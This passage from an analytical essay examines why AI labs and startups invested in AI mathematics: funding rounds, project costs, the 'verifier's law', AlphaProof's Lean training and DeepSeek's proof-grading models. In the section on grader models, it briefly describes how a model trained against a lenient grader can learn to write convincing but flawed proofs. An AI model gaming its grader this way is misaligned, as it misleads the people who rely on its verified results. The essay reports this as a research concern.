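Formal proof brought in even less revenue than research mathematics, at least for the startups that specialized in it. Harmonic was "pre-revenue" in November 2025, according to Reuters' *Robinhood CEO’s math-focused AI startup Harmonic valued at $1.45 billion*. Vlad Tenev, who runs the trading app Robinhood, and Tudor Achim had founded it two years earlier. Mathematicians were using Harmonic's Aristotle for free to check complex proofs. Achim, Harmonic's chief executive, said the company would explore commercialization later and spend most of the money it had just raised on computing power.

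Axiom, another startup that trains AI to write proofs in Lean, had no product when its founder, Carina Hong, began talking to investors in 2025. It raised $200 million in March 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Verifiable AI startup Axiom raises $200M to prove AI-generated code is safe* (2026). The Information and Bloomberg Law's *Robinhood CEO’s AI Math Startup Valued at Nearly $900 Million* (2025) give the figures for Harmonic's earlier rounds.

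| Date | Company | Amount raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall 2024 | Harmonic | $75 million | $325 million |
| July 2025 | Harmonic | $100 million | $875 million |
| October 2025 | Axiom | $64 million | — |
| November 2025 | Harmonic | $120 million | $1.45 billion |
| March 2026 | Axiom | $200 million | $1.6 billion |

The two companies raised $559 million in about a year and a half. Harmonic's valuation more than quadrupled over its three funding rounds without any sales, so current revenue cannot have attracted its investors. The companies' pitches give some idea of what did.

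In mid-2025 Hong told potential investors that Axiom would sell to hedge funds and quantitative traders, who need fast answers to complex mathematical questions about the value of assets. By March 2026 Axiom instead proposed to prove that AI-written code is correct and safe. Two partners at Menlo Ventures, which led the funding round, wrote that code that "frequently works" is a "terrifying standard" for critical infrastructure. They argued that every company using AI-generated code was accepting an unknown risk, which would make the potential market enormous.

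Axiom changed its intended customers within about nine months but kept the same basic technology, an AI that writes proofs in Lean. That makes it look more like a company seeking buyers for a technology than one that built what buyers had asked for. But startups often change their plans, and AI was writing much more code in 2026 than when Hong began raising money. She may have noticed a better market as it appeared.

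Harmonic's pitch changed less. In November 2025 the company was already talking about industries where errors are dangerous or expensive, such as aerospace and finance, and Achim said there was also demand from carmakers. Two months later, Tenev predicted in a statement to Axios that AI would write the vast majority of software and hardware and that formal proofs would verify it. Harmonic's founders also believed that mathematics is the basis of reasoning in general, which is a separate reason to invest.

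Harmonic began charging in 2026. In October it announced that Aristotle could verify software written in C and chip designs written in Verilog, with usage-based pricing, according to KSL's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification*. The announcement mentioned satisfied users but gave no revenue figure. Axiom has continued to work on pure mathematics. In late November 2026 it announced a Lean proof of the extended Riemann hypothesis for two families of number fields, which are number systems that extend the ordinary fractions, according to 凤凰网's *Axiom宣布证明扩展黎曼假设，并找到广义拉马努金-彼得松猜想新证明路径* (2026). The proof may bring Axiom attention, but the company isn't selling it and has put the code online for anyone to download.

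### Were the labs buying future demand?

A supporter of the demand-driven explanation can reply that the companies were investing for future customers. Harmonic's new product is the best evidence for this, because with it the company is selling much the same skill that it had developed by working on theorems.

Harmonic's product page for Aristotle illustrates the method with Heartbleed, a bug disclosed in 2014. An attacker could send a server a short message but say it was long, and the server would reply with extra data from its memory, which might include passwords. To rule out a bug like this, a programmer writes in plain English that the response is never longer than the request. A program that doesn't use AI translates the code into Lean, and Aristotle translates the programmer's sentence into a theorem about that code. Aristotle then searches for a proof, and Lean checks each step.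 If the theorem is false, Aristotle provides an input that triggers the bug. If it can't settle the question, it marks the property as unresolved.

People were paying for this kind of guarantee before AI could provide it. One of Harmonic's users, a verification engineer at the chip company Tensordyne, says that formal verification used to have a steep learning curve and required engineers to write the properties by hand. The money companies already spend on such engineers is evidence of demand that predates the investment in AI mathematics and does not depend on it. An investor in 2024 could reasonably have expected a cheaper way of verifying chips to sell.

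Harmonic was offering paid verification of C and Verilog a little more than two years after AlphaProof's olympiad result, much sooner than the eight to fifteen years that Utterback estimated for innovations in general. The product page quotes Tensordyne and the DIII-D fusion laboratory, which used Aristotle to reproduce part of its reactor-control software in four hours. These testimonials, which Harmonic chose, show that the product has users, but it is still unclear how much they are spending.

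The larger labs have also begun to verify software. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) compares this with seL4, an operating system kernel that took 20 person-years to verify. Because open-source libraries are free, the project is much clearer evidence that proofs have become cheaper than that anyone will pay more for them. Lower costs could still create a large market. If a proof that once took years of expert work takes a few hours, companies may order proofs for software they would never have considered verifying before.

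Cryptography could make mathematical AI valuable to governments as well. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) names no algorithms. The companies told the US government before telling the public, and both moved up their own switch to newer standards. An intelligence agency might pay a great deal for such a discovery, or to keep it from rivals. But nobody appears to have commissioned this work. Both companies found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and they are withholding the methods rather than selling them.

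Neither example shows why anyone invested in mathematics in 2024. That would take statements or plans from 2024 and 2025 that mention such uses.

Expected revenue is a reasonable explanation for at least part of the money that went into Harmonic and Axiom. Achim's remarks about software in November 2025, made before Harmonic had anything to sell, match what it sold a year later. Hong's plan in mid-2025 was also aimed at specific customers, although they were traders.

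The same case is harder to make for the general labs. *AI as a Scientific Collaborator*, which OpenAI published in January 2026, predicts that mathematical AI will soon make mathematicians and science and engineering teams more productive, with faster translation of messy problems into mathematics and fewer mistakes in long derivations. It does not mention verifying commercial software or breaking codes. The report was written for the public and came out six months after OpenAI's gold-medal score, so it is weak evidence of why the company's managers approved the work. It does identify one group with money to spend, since engineering companies might well pay to reduce mistakes. But they would be paying for better engineering, so their demand would have been a reason to do the work only if OpenAI expected training on proofs to help with engineering.

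## How much did the labs spend on mathematics?

Whether the labs needed a commercial reason to work on mathematics depends partly on how much they spent on it. A company that spends billions of dollars a year on research can let a few people try something for several months without asking who will buy the result. If mathematics took a tenth of the research budget, managers would have to expect a large return, and the lack of customers would be much more puzzling.

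The dedicated mathematics projects of 2024 and 2025 seem to have cost between a few million and a few tens of millions of dollars each, which was probably cheap enough for them to go ahead without customers. The labs also trained their general models on mathematics, but nobody outside the companies knows what that cost.

### OpenAI's olympiad team

OpenAI's gold-medal score in 2025 came from a core team of three people, Wei, Brown and Sheryl Hsu. In Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Wei said the ideas had started to come together about six months earlier and the final push took only a couple of months. Brown said Wei did most of the work.

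The final push took three people two months, or half a year of one person's time. At $10 million per person per year, a deliberately high estimate, it would have cost OpenAI $5 million in pay. Six months of work by all three would have cost $15 million.

OpenAI does not seem to have asked for much justification. Wei said they started because they felt a gold medal might be possible. Brown said many colleagues doubted the technique but thought Wei should be free to explore it. About two months before the contest, one researcher at the company put the chance of gold below one in three. Companies often accept odds like that for a small project, but rarely for one that uses a large part of the budget.

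The team could be small because it relied on colleagues who had trained the underlying model, built the reinforcement learning and made the model run efficiently. Brown and Wei had earlier spent years on systems that could each play a single game, such as poker or Diplomacy. This time they chose techniques that OpenAI already used in other systems or planned to use. OpenAI would therefore have incurred some of the cost even without an interest in the olympiad.

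### AlphaProof's computing bill

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof was a more specialized project, so its costs are easier to isolate. Its main training reportedly took about 80,000 TPU-days. A TPU-day is one TPU, a chip Google designs for AI, running for a day.

AlphaProof's main training took 1.92 million chip-hours. *Beyond the Library* (2026), a paper on translating research mathematics into formal language, uses $3 an hour as a standard price for renting a GPU, the kind of chip that most other AI developers use. At that price, the training would have cost about $5.8 million. The price is only a rough guide, because AlphaProof trained on Google's TPUs, and Google presumably pays less to run its own chips than a customer pays to rent them. But the total would still be only $7.7 million at $4 an hour, and $1.9 million at $1.

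AlphaProof also needed computing power for each problem it tried, and on the hardest ones it kept training while it worked. Hubert and colleagues report how often it solved past olympiad problems with different amounts of computing. The dollar figures below again assume $3 an hour.

| Computing per problem | Cost | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | $0.10 | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
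| 12 TPU-hours | $36 | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
| 50 TPU-days | $3,600 | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
| 500 TPU-days | $36,000 | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

If AlphaProof had used 500 TPU-days on each of the five non-geometry problems in the 2024 contest, the total cost would have been $180,000, which is small compared with the cost of training.

In the table, going from 50 to 500 TPU-days costs another $32,400 per problem and solves fewer than three more combinatorics problems in every hundred, so each additional solution costs about $1.2 million. Google DeepMind could have spent far more on the 2024 contest and still missed both combinatorics problems.

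Staff may have cost more than computing. The AlphaProof paper has 39 authors. If each had worked on it for a year at a cost of $500,000, their pay would have come to $19.5 million, more than three times the computing estimate for the main training. Some probably spent less than a year on it, since the list includes Demis Hassabis, who was running the company. But the project may have taken longer than a year, which would raise the staff cost. The computing estimate is also too low, because it leaves out trial runs.

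Staff pay and main training for AlphaProof would together have cost about $25 million. *Inside OpenAI's unit economics* (2026) estimates that OpenAI spent $16 billion on research and development in 2025, including salaries and computing. AlphaProof would have taken about 0.16% of that. OpenAI's budget is only a rough guide to Google DeepMind's, but even if DeepMind had a quarter as much to spend, AlphaProof would have taken less than 1%.

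### What the low figures leave out

These estimates count only what the labs spent on the olympiad projects. OpenAI's three researchers could work quickly because the company had already paid for an excellent general model, and a fuller estimate would count part of that model's cost as spending on mathematics.

It is hard to know how much of the labs' spending went to mathematics. *Inside OpenAI's unit economics* faces the same problem in estimating what GPT-5 cost to develop. The total could vary a great deal depending on whether it includes research on earlier reasoning models or failed experiments. The same is true of spending on mathematics.

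The relevant cost in deciding whether to enter the olympiad was the extra cost beyond building the general models, which OpenAI would have built anyway because its main product, ChatGPT, depended on them. In that sense, demand helped pay for AI mathematics, since customers who paid for help with emails and code helped fund the models that made an olympiad attempt cheap. But their demand doesn't explain why OpenAI used the models for mathematics.

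The extra cost of mathematics in ordinary training is much less clear. AI companies began using reinforcement learning on language models around 2024, partly with thousands of mathematics problems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026). The labs do not publish the share of this training that goes to mathematics. To take two invented percentages, mathematics training would cost $160 million a year at 1% of a $16 billion research budget and $800 million at 5%. Either amount would be far larger than the cost of the olympiad projects, and a company would want a good reason to spend it.

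Counting only successful projects also understates what the labs spent on mathematics. If a lab backs three projects at $5 million each and one wins a medal, the lab has spent $15 million to get that medal. The labs rarely describe the attempts that failed.

The low-cost argument is weakest for the startups. Harmonic and Axiom raised $559 million, nearly a hundred times the estimated cost of AlphaProof's main training. They may not have spent it all, but mathematics was their main business, so their investors can't have treated it as a small sideline and must have expected the companies to become valuable somehow.

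The low cost explains why the large labs could afford to work on mathematics, but not why they chose it. On a budget of $16 billion, OpenAI could pay for 3,200 projects at $5 million each, so it could also have had three researchers spend six months on another capability, such as wedding planning. The low cost does weaken the claim that money determines how fast a capability improves, because AI mathematics improved greatly with only a few million dollars of dedicated spending.

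### Did spending grow in 2026?

In September 2026 OpenAI probably spent about as much on the Navier–Stokes problem as Google DeepMind had spent on AlphaProof's main training. OpenAI executives put the cost of solving it in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). OpenAI reports that its agents wrote about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) while solving it, and about 300 billion across all the problems they attempted.

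The programmer Simon Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's best released model at the time. At that price, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost $6.5 million. The real cost could be higher, because the unreleased model was more capable than Astra and may have been more expensive to run. It could also be lower, since public prices presumably include some profit.

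OpenAI made this decision quickly, starting work on the day its researchers heard rumors that two Millennium problems had been solved. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote, "We were curious if ours could do it too." During the run, nearly 100 agents working for about 50 hours solved a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was within reach and moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems. The Straits Times describes the problem as having no clear practical value. OpenAI pursued it because it looked solvable, and could afford to because $15 million is about 0.1% of its estimated research spending for 2025.

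Most results cost far less. In August 2026 OpenAI solved ten problems that had seen no progress on the main question for at least a decade. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000 in total, or about $200 per problem, at the prices of OpenAI's Sol model. This excludes the cost of the formal proofs and of the people who helped write the papers. It also isn't clear whether it includes problems that the model failed to solve.

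Counting failed attempts greatly raises the estimate of computing used per result. For its mass release in October, OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 problems and sorted the resulting papers into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If each group is one result and each failed attempt also took three hours, the total is about 32 hours per result. It could easily be higher, because a model may work longest on the problems it never solves.

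Researchers outside the companies have published costs that do include failures. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tested AI systems on 68 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, chosen because a human solution to any one would merit a paper in a good journal. The best system solved about 3% at $300 per attempt, so each solution cost roughly $10,000. *OEIS Open* (2026) used 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, most of them presumably much less important, and spent at most $50 on each. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes a system that coordinates many calls to a language model. Expert referees graded its answers to research problems. *Eureka* (2026) covers PutnamBench, a set of Lean problems from an undergraduate contest.

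| Test | Cost per problem | Solved | Cost per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Eureka*, contest problems | $0.17 | 670 of 672 | $0.17 |
| *OEIS Open*, best model | up to $50 | 30% | up to $167 |
| *ProofCouncil*, research problems | about $350 | 6 of 9 | about $525 |
| *FrontierMath Erdős*, best system | $300 | 3% | about $10,000 |

Google DeepMind's newer system, AlphaProof Nexus, had similar costs on Erdős problems. It solved 9 of 353 at a few hundred dollars per problem, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind’s AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*. If that means $300 for each problem attempted, each solution cost about $12,000.

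As with AlphaProof, the last few problems cost the most to solve. In the *ProofCouncil* comparison, GPT-5.5 Pro solved four of the nine problems with a single query each, at about $12 per query. The more elaborate system solved two more, at an extra cost of about $1,500 each.

Running AI on contest mathematics has meanwhile become very cheap. *Beyond the Library* estimates that Seed-Prover 1.5, an earlier system from the Chinese company ByteDance, cost about $169 per PutnamBench problem. Attempting all 672 problems at that rate would cost nearly $114,000. Eureka, a public service that runs a freely downloadable model, attempts them all for about $114. A university department could easily pay that without a commercial customer.

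Some of the largest costs are still unknown. Alpöge has not disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing power he used for the Riemann hypothesis, as Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out. Epoch AI complains in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* that AI companies have disclosed little about the experiments behind their most impressive results. Token counts also leave out the pay of research mathematicians such as Alpöge and Ryu. OpenAI has promised 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models, and plans to fund workshops and conferences about AI's results.

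Total spending on mathematics therefore probably rose in 2026, even as the cost of a typical solution fell. But the increase came after the gold medals, so it can't explain them. OpenAI started its most expensive known run because a new model was already doing unusually well at mathematics.

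## Does cheap verification explain the speed?

AI mathematics made a lot of progress on a few million dollars. The usual explanation is that verifying an answer can take far less work than finding it, so a model can learn from an enormous number of attempts without anyone reading them. This explains much of why the labs' work succeeded, but less of why they chose mathematics, because they ignored many other tasks that are just as easy to check.

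### The verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei (not Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's olympiad work) sets out a general version of this explanation in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A Sudoku can take a long time to solve, but checking a completed grid is trivial. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

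According to Jason Wei's "verifier's law", the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. He lists five conditions that make a task verifiable. Mathematical tasks can meet most of them if they have a final answer to compare with a key or a formal proof to check in Lean.

| Condition | Final answer and key | Formal proof in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes | Yes |
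| Checking takes seconds | Yes | Usually |
| A computer can check many solutions at once | Yes | Yes |
| The check closely tracks quality | Partly, since a bad argument can reach the right answer | Yes, if the formal statement is right |
| It is easy to rank solutions | No | Partly, by length |

The last condition matters less than it seems to, because most tests only mark an attempt right or wrong, but a developer can average the results of many attempts. A model that solves a problem in 4 of 100 attempts is doing better than one that solves it in 1 of 100.

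People can also make a task easier to check by writing an answer key, or a set of tests for a computer program. That takes work once, and afterwards each check takes almost none. Mathematics had a head start on this preparation, because contests had published problems with answers for decades and mathematicians had spent years building Lean's library, Mathlib.

### Matching answers to a key

Training against answer keys was enough to produce very fast progress. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers went from poor to nearly perfect scores on contests such as the American Invitational Mathematics Examination within a year.

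However, an answer key can't show whether the argument behind an answer is sound. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) recruited 13 judges, all of whom had competed at the IMO or reached the last stages of selection for it, to grade 5,062 proofs by six language models. On problems with final answers, requiring a correct proof as well lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by 8% and that of OpenAI's o3 by almost 30%. Training o3 further against an answer key would therefore have rewarded many bad arguments.

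Google DeepMind found a larger gap on harder problems. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) gave models 400 olympiad problems with short answers and 30 advanced problems that required proofs. Grok 4 scored 73.1% on the answers and 18.6% on the proofs. The version of Gemini Deep Think that had reached gold at the IMO scored 80.0% and 65.7%. The two models were only 7 points apart on answers but 47 points apart on proofs, a difference that can't be explained by the proof problems being harder, even if they were. A model that is good at finding answers does not seem to be automatically good at writing proofs.

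Even comparing answers takes some care. A model may write "all real numbers except −4" where the answer key gives the same set in interval notation. Luong and colleagues used a language model to compare answers, and it agreed with human graders on 791 of 800. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) finds that the choice of checker makes little difference to training when the answers are mostly numbers, but a large difference when they are complicated expressions.

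Many olympiad problems have no final answer, so they can't be graded with an answer key. The fraction problem from the first IMO, for example, asks only for a proof.

### How AlphaProof learned from Lean

Lean can check such a proof, but in 2024 there was little Lean code to train a model on. Google DeepMind said that text in ordinary language was orders of magnitude more plentiful. The company therefore had to create most of AlphaProof's training problems itself.

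It began with a fairly small neural network already trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text. It then trained the network on about 300,000 steps from the human-written proofs in Mathlib. Each example paired the state of an unfinished proof with the next step a person had taken. The network could then write valid Lean, but it was still a weak prover.

The next stage was autoformalization. Experts translated about 2,500 problems into Lean by hand, and Hubert and colleagues used these translations to train a version of Gemini to do the same. It turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million Lean statements, because it produced several versions of each problem and the team ran it again whenever it improved. Translation took about 100,000 TPU-days, compared with 80,000 for AlphaProof's main training, and would add about $7 million to the earlier estimate of the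 project's cost.

AlphaProof then practiced on the statements. A scheduling program picked one and randomly assigned AlphaProof to prove or disprove it. The network generated possible next steps, Lean carried them out and returned what remained to be shown, and a search program followed the most promising branches. The scheduler favored new statements and those AlphaProof solved only sometimes. After AlphaProof proved a statement twelve times in a row, the statement's priority fell to a thousandth of the usual level.

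When Lean accepted a proof or disproof, the network trained on its steps. The team discarded failed attempts, but the scheduler allowed a longer search on the next try. Each step also carried a small penalty, which pushed the network toward short proofs. As training went on, AlphaProof proved or disproved a growing share of the 80 million statements and got better at contest problems it had not trained on.

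Many of the translations were wrong. Shortly before the 2024 contest, the translator was right on its first try for only 60% of a sample of 50 IMO problems. But a wrong translation is still a precise mathematical statement, and Lean can check a proof or disproof of it. Suppose the translator writes 14n + 2 instead of 14n + 3 in the fraction problem. The new statement is false, because when n is 2 the numerator is 46 and the denominator is 30, and both are even. If AlphaProof finds this counterexample, Lean accepts the disproof and the network gets useful practice at finding counterexamples.

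A mistake in an answer key does more harm than a mistranslated statement, because it makes training reward wrong answers. Lean still checks proofs of a mistranslated statement correctly. At worst, the statement is usually too easy for AlphaProof to learn much from, for example because its assumptions contradict each other. AlphaProof then soon proves it every time, and the scheduler stops choosing it.

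Faithful translation did matter at the contest itself, so experts translated those problems by hand. Some problems required an answer as well as a proof, such as all the functions with a certain property. A language model suggested 500 candidate answers for each of these problems, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each candidate. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers for one problem and 98% for another, but only 7% for the hardest.

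For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also kept training during the contest. A language model wrote hundreds of thousands of variants of each problem, including simpler cases, generalizations and possible intermediate steps. For the fraction problem, one variant might cover only even values of n. Another might be to prove that 14n + 3 and 7n + 1 have no common divisor greater than 1, a useful step toward the original. AlphaProof trained on the variants as it had in its main training until it could prove the original, which is why its solutions took days. On past IMO problems, training on variants raised its success rate from 43.7% to 58.3%.

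AlphaProof is strong evidence for the verifier's law. No team of mathematicians could have graded attempts at 80 million problems, and without grades the network would have had nothing to learn from after training on Mathlib.

### A gold medal without Lean

OpenAI's gold-medal model of 2025 is a harder case, because it wrote its proofs in ordinary prose and did not use Lean. In his announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, Alexander Wei described olympiad solutions as "hard-to-verify, multi-page proofs" and said that progress on them required going beyond "clear-cut, verifiable rewards".

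The team avoided Lean on purpose. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Brown said that its priority was general reasoning and that Lean has limitations. Alexander Wei added that informal reasoning applies to much more of the world than people can formalize. The team first got excited about its technique because it improved results on tasks that are hard to verify. Brown and Hsu both said that they couldn't grade the proofs.

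Some readers of the announcement objected that proofs are a poor example of something hard to verify. A proof is either valid or not, and experts usually agree about it after a few hours. In principle, someone can also translate it into Lean and check it by computer. If these readers are right, OpenAI's technique may have worked because mathematics is ultimately easy to check, and it could fail on tasks such as giving business advice. Others replied that "hard to verify" only meant much harder than comparing two numbers.

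Experts agree about most proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues had about a tenth of their proofs graded by two judges, who agreed 90.4% of the time. If each judge errs independently with probability p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so (1 − p)² + p² = 0.904. This gives an error rate of about 5% per judge. Experts would presumably agree much less often about advice on business strategy.

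But experts grade proofs far too slowly for reinforcement learning. The 13 judges took four weeks to grade 5,062 proofs. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes a small training run with 500 updates, each based on eight attempts at each of 64 tasks, for a total of 256,000 attempts. If each attempt were a proof, the same judges would need almost four years to grade them all.

Translating the proofs into Lean was not a practical alternative in mid-2025 either. AlphaProof's translator had often failed on the statement of a problem, which is much shorter than a proof. Models were also much worse at writing proofs in Lean than in prose. Gemini 2.5 Pro, writing in prose, solved four times as many problems from the Putnam, an American undergraduate contest, as the best specialized Lean model that Dekoninck and colleagues considered.

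The objectors were therefore right in principle, but in 2025 OpenAI still needed another way to judge its model's proofs. The objectors' argument has since become stronger. By September 2026, OpenAI could produce a Lean version of its Navier–Stokes proof within a day, and Eureka could solve nearly every Putnam problem in Lean.

Models were at first better at proofs in prose than in Lean, which is also evidence against a simple reading of the verifier's law. Lean proofs are far easier to check, so on that reading models should have mastered them first. The law leaves out how much a model has learned before reinforcement learning begins, and models had been trained on far more mathematics in prose than in Lean.

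OpenAI has not published how it rewarded its model's proofs. It said it had not trained the model specifically for IMO problems, as Willison notes, but this doesn't rule out training on other proofs. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* mentions rumors from the summer of 2025 that OpenAI had a "universal verifier", which would make reinforcement learning work in every field. OpenAI had not released such a verifier when the article was published.

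### Models that grade proofs

If people are too slow and Lean is impractical, a lab can train a second model to grade the first. In November 2025, four months after the gold medals, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek explained in detail how it had done this.

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 contest problems that require proofs. They had a model write proofs and asked experts to score a sample of them, giving 1 to a complete proof, 0.5 to one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a fatally flawed one. They then trained a grader to predict these scores. Its reward was 1 minus the distance between its score and the experts', so giving a 1 to a proof the experts had scored 0.5 earned a reward of 0.5.

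The grader could still give a bad proof the right score while citing a mistake that wasn't there. The team trained a second grader to check whether the mistakes in the first grader's report were real and justified the score. After the team added this check to the first grader's training, the average quality of its reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the second grader, and its scores remained as accurate as before.

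The team next trained a model to write proofs, using the grader's score for most of the reward. The other 24% depended on how well the model assessed its own proof. A worthless proof received nothing if the model rated it perfect, but up to 0.24 if the model identified the flaws. A correct proof with an accurate assessment received the full 1.

As the writer improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the grader needed new examples to learn from. DeepSeek had the grader examine each new proof many times and the second grader check any faults it reported. A proof received the low score if enough of those reports held up and a 1 if none did. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human scoring entirely.

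The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. For the hardest problems, it began with 64 proofs and graded each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 gradings before the first revision. Experts marked the final proofs, so these results don't depend on the model's own grading. But both contests were over before the model came out, and some solutions may have been in its training data.

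DeepSeek's work suggests that a lab can create a cheap check for prose proofs. Most of the expert work came at the start, and afterwards the automatic graders could score as many proofs as the company had computing power for. This makes it plausible that OpenAI also relied on an automatic grader, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI did.

The reliability of these graders depends heavily on which proofs they are tested on. GPT-5 matched the human verdict on 90.8% of the ordinary model-written proofs used by Dekoninck and colleagues, about as often as a second judge would. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a harder set of 888 proofs of university-level problems, favoring those on which an automatic grader gave inconsistent verdicts. GPT-5.5 accepted 79% of the valid proofs and rejected 73% of the invalid ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96% of the valid proofs but rejected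 only 38% of the invalid ones. Newer models may do better.

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted subtle errors in solutions to problems from the American olympiad. None of the 20 models they tested agreed with experts as closely as the experts agreed with each other.

Graders can be useful even when they are often wrong about single proofs. In tests by Luong and colleagues, the best model put a proof into the right one of four categories only 54% of the time when given only the problem and the proof. But when their grader also had a reference solution and marking guidelines, and they averaged its scores over 30 problems, its ranking of models was very close to the experts' (a correlation of 0.93 to 0.96, where 1 is perfect). The correlation was 0.87 over 170 experimental systems that Google DeepMind built on the way to its gold medal.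 Researchers can probably use a grader this accurate to see which of their ideas are working.

Random grading errors tend to average out in reinforcement learning, but a model trained against a grader that is consistently too lenient can learn to write flawed proofs that look convincing. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) treats a gap between automatic and human scores as a possible sign of this, though it found the two sets of scores highly consistent for its own system.

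One remedy is to grade each proof several times and accept it only if it passes every time, as Kong and colleagues do with eight gradings. If a grader misses a fatal flaw 60% of the time and its mistakes are independent, all eight gradings will miss the flaw only 1.7% of the time. In practice the mistakes are not independent, and *LeanPRM* reports that all four graders it compared mislabeled the same 26 proofs. *LeanPRM* trains its own grader on prose proofs whose formal versions Lean has accepted, which brings some of Lean's reliability to the grading of ordinary mathematical writing.

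### Why cheap checking doesn't explain the choice

Easy verification therefore explains much of the success, whether the check came from an answer key, Lean or a trained grader. But it doesn't by itself explain why anyone made the effort, because the verifier's law, which is about how easily developers can train an AI on a task, doesn't predict which tasks they will want to work on.

The labs neglected many tasks that are easy to check. A short program could generate millions of decimal comparisons with answers, yet leading models were still getting wrong which of 9.11 and 9.8 is larger shortly before the gold medals.

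It might be fairer to compare mathematics with other tasks that are hard to do but easy to check. Scheduling is one, and it has potential customers. The labs may have worked on it, but they did not assign their best-known researchers to a public race to master it. Easy checking made mathematics a good candidate, but something else must have made the labs prefer it to other such tasks.

Google DeepMind picked mathematics because it was easy to check, and chose Lean because it guarantees that a proof is correct. OpenAI's team gave nearly the opposite reason for picking the same subject. Alexander Wei said that prose proofs were interesting because they are hard to verify, like many other tasks.

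Both reasons can make sense, because mathematical checks vary widely in difficulty. A researcher teaching a model to judge long arguments needs to know when its judgments are wrong. Experts or Lean can settle this in mathematics, while in business strategy there may be no way to find out. But this makes mathematics attractive only to a lab that already wants better judgment on other tasks, which is a different kind of motive.

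A defender of the explanation can reply that cheap checking lowers the cost of trying, so even a weak motive is enough. For example, a project that costs $5 million and has a one-in-three chance of success is worth trying if success would be worth more than $15 million to the lab. If experts also had to spend an hour grading each of 256,000 proofs, at $100 an hour, the cost would rise to $30.6 million, and success would have to be worth about $92 million. A lab might well get $15 million worth of publicity, recruiting and satisfaction from a gold medal, but it would probably need a plan to sell something before it could expect $92 million.

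This reply fits the informal way OpenAI's olympiad project began. When trying is cheap, a lab may go ahead for modest future revenue, for prestige or because a researcher is curious, so the investment reveals little about its motives and the absence of customers is much less surprising.

The reply doesn't work for Harmonic and Axiom. Lean checks their proofs as easily as anyone else's, but their investors put in far too much money for the motive to have been weak.

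## Did labs invest because mathematics improves reasoning in general?

The labs may have preferred mathematics to other easily checked tasks because they expected it to make their models reason better about everything else. Researchers at OpenAI and Harmonic have said so, probably sincerely, but it is less clear that they were right. In published experiments, training on mathematics makes models better at some other tasks and worse at others. There is better evidence that training methods developed on mathematics work on other tasks.

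Spillover can take two forms. In skill transfer, a model that has learned to write proofs also gets better at other tasks, such as finding a loophole in a contract. In technique transfer, developers take a method that worked for training a model on proofs and use it to train models on contracts. The model that wrote the proofs may then be no better at contracts than before, and the lab never has to release it.

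A lab could have invested in mathematics because it believed that training on mathematics improves reasoning in general, even if that belief was wrong. Experiments that find little skill transfer therefore don't show that the labs had some other motive, unless the labs knew the results when they invested.

### What the companies said

In an interview, Sequoia Capital asked OpenAI's olympiad team whether being great at competition mathematics makes a model great at everything else. Alexander Wei said the team had focused on general techniques for improving reinforcement learning and was excited to use them outside mathematics. He didn't claim that skill at competition mathematics itself carries over. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), Hsu, too, described developing techniques that could be used elsewhere. Hsu said that everything in the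 project also had to help with building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level ability in every area, and "better models that users can actually use".

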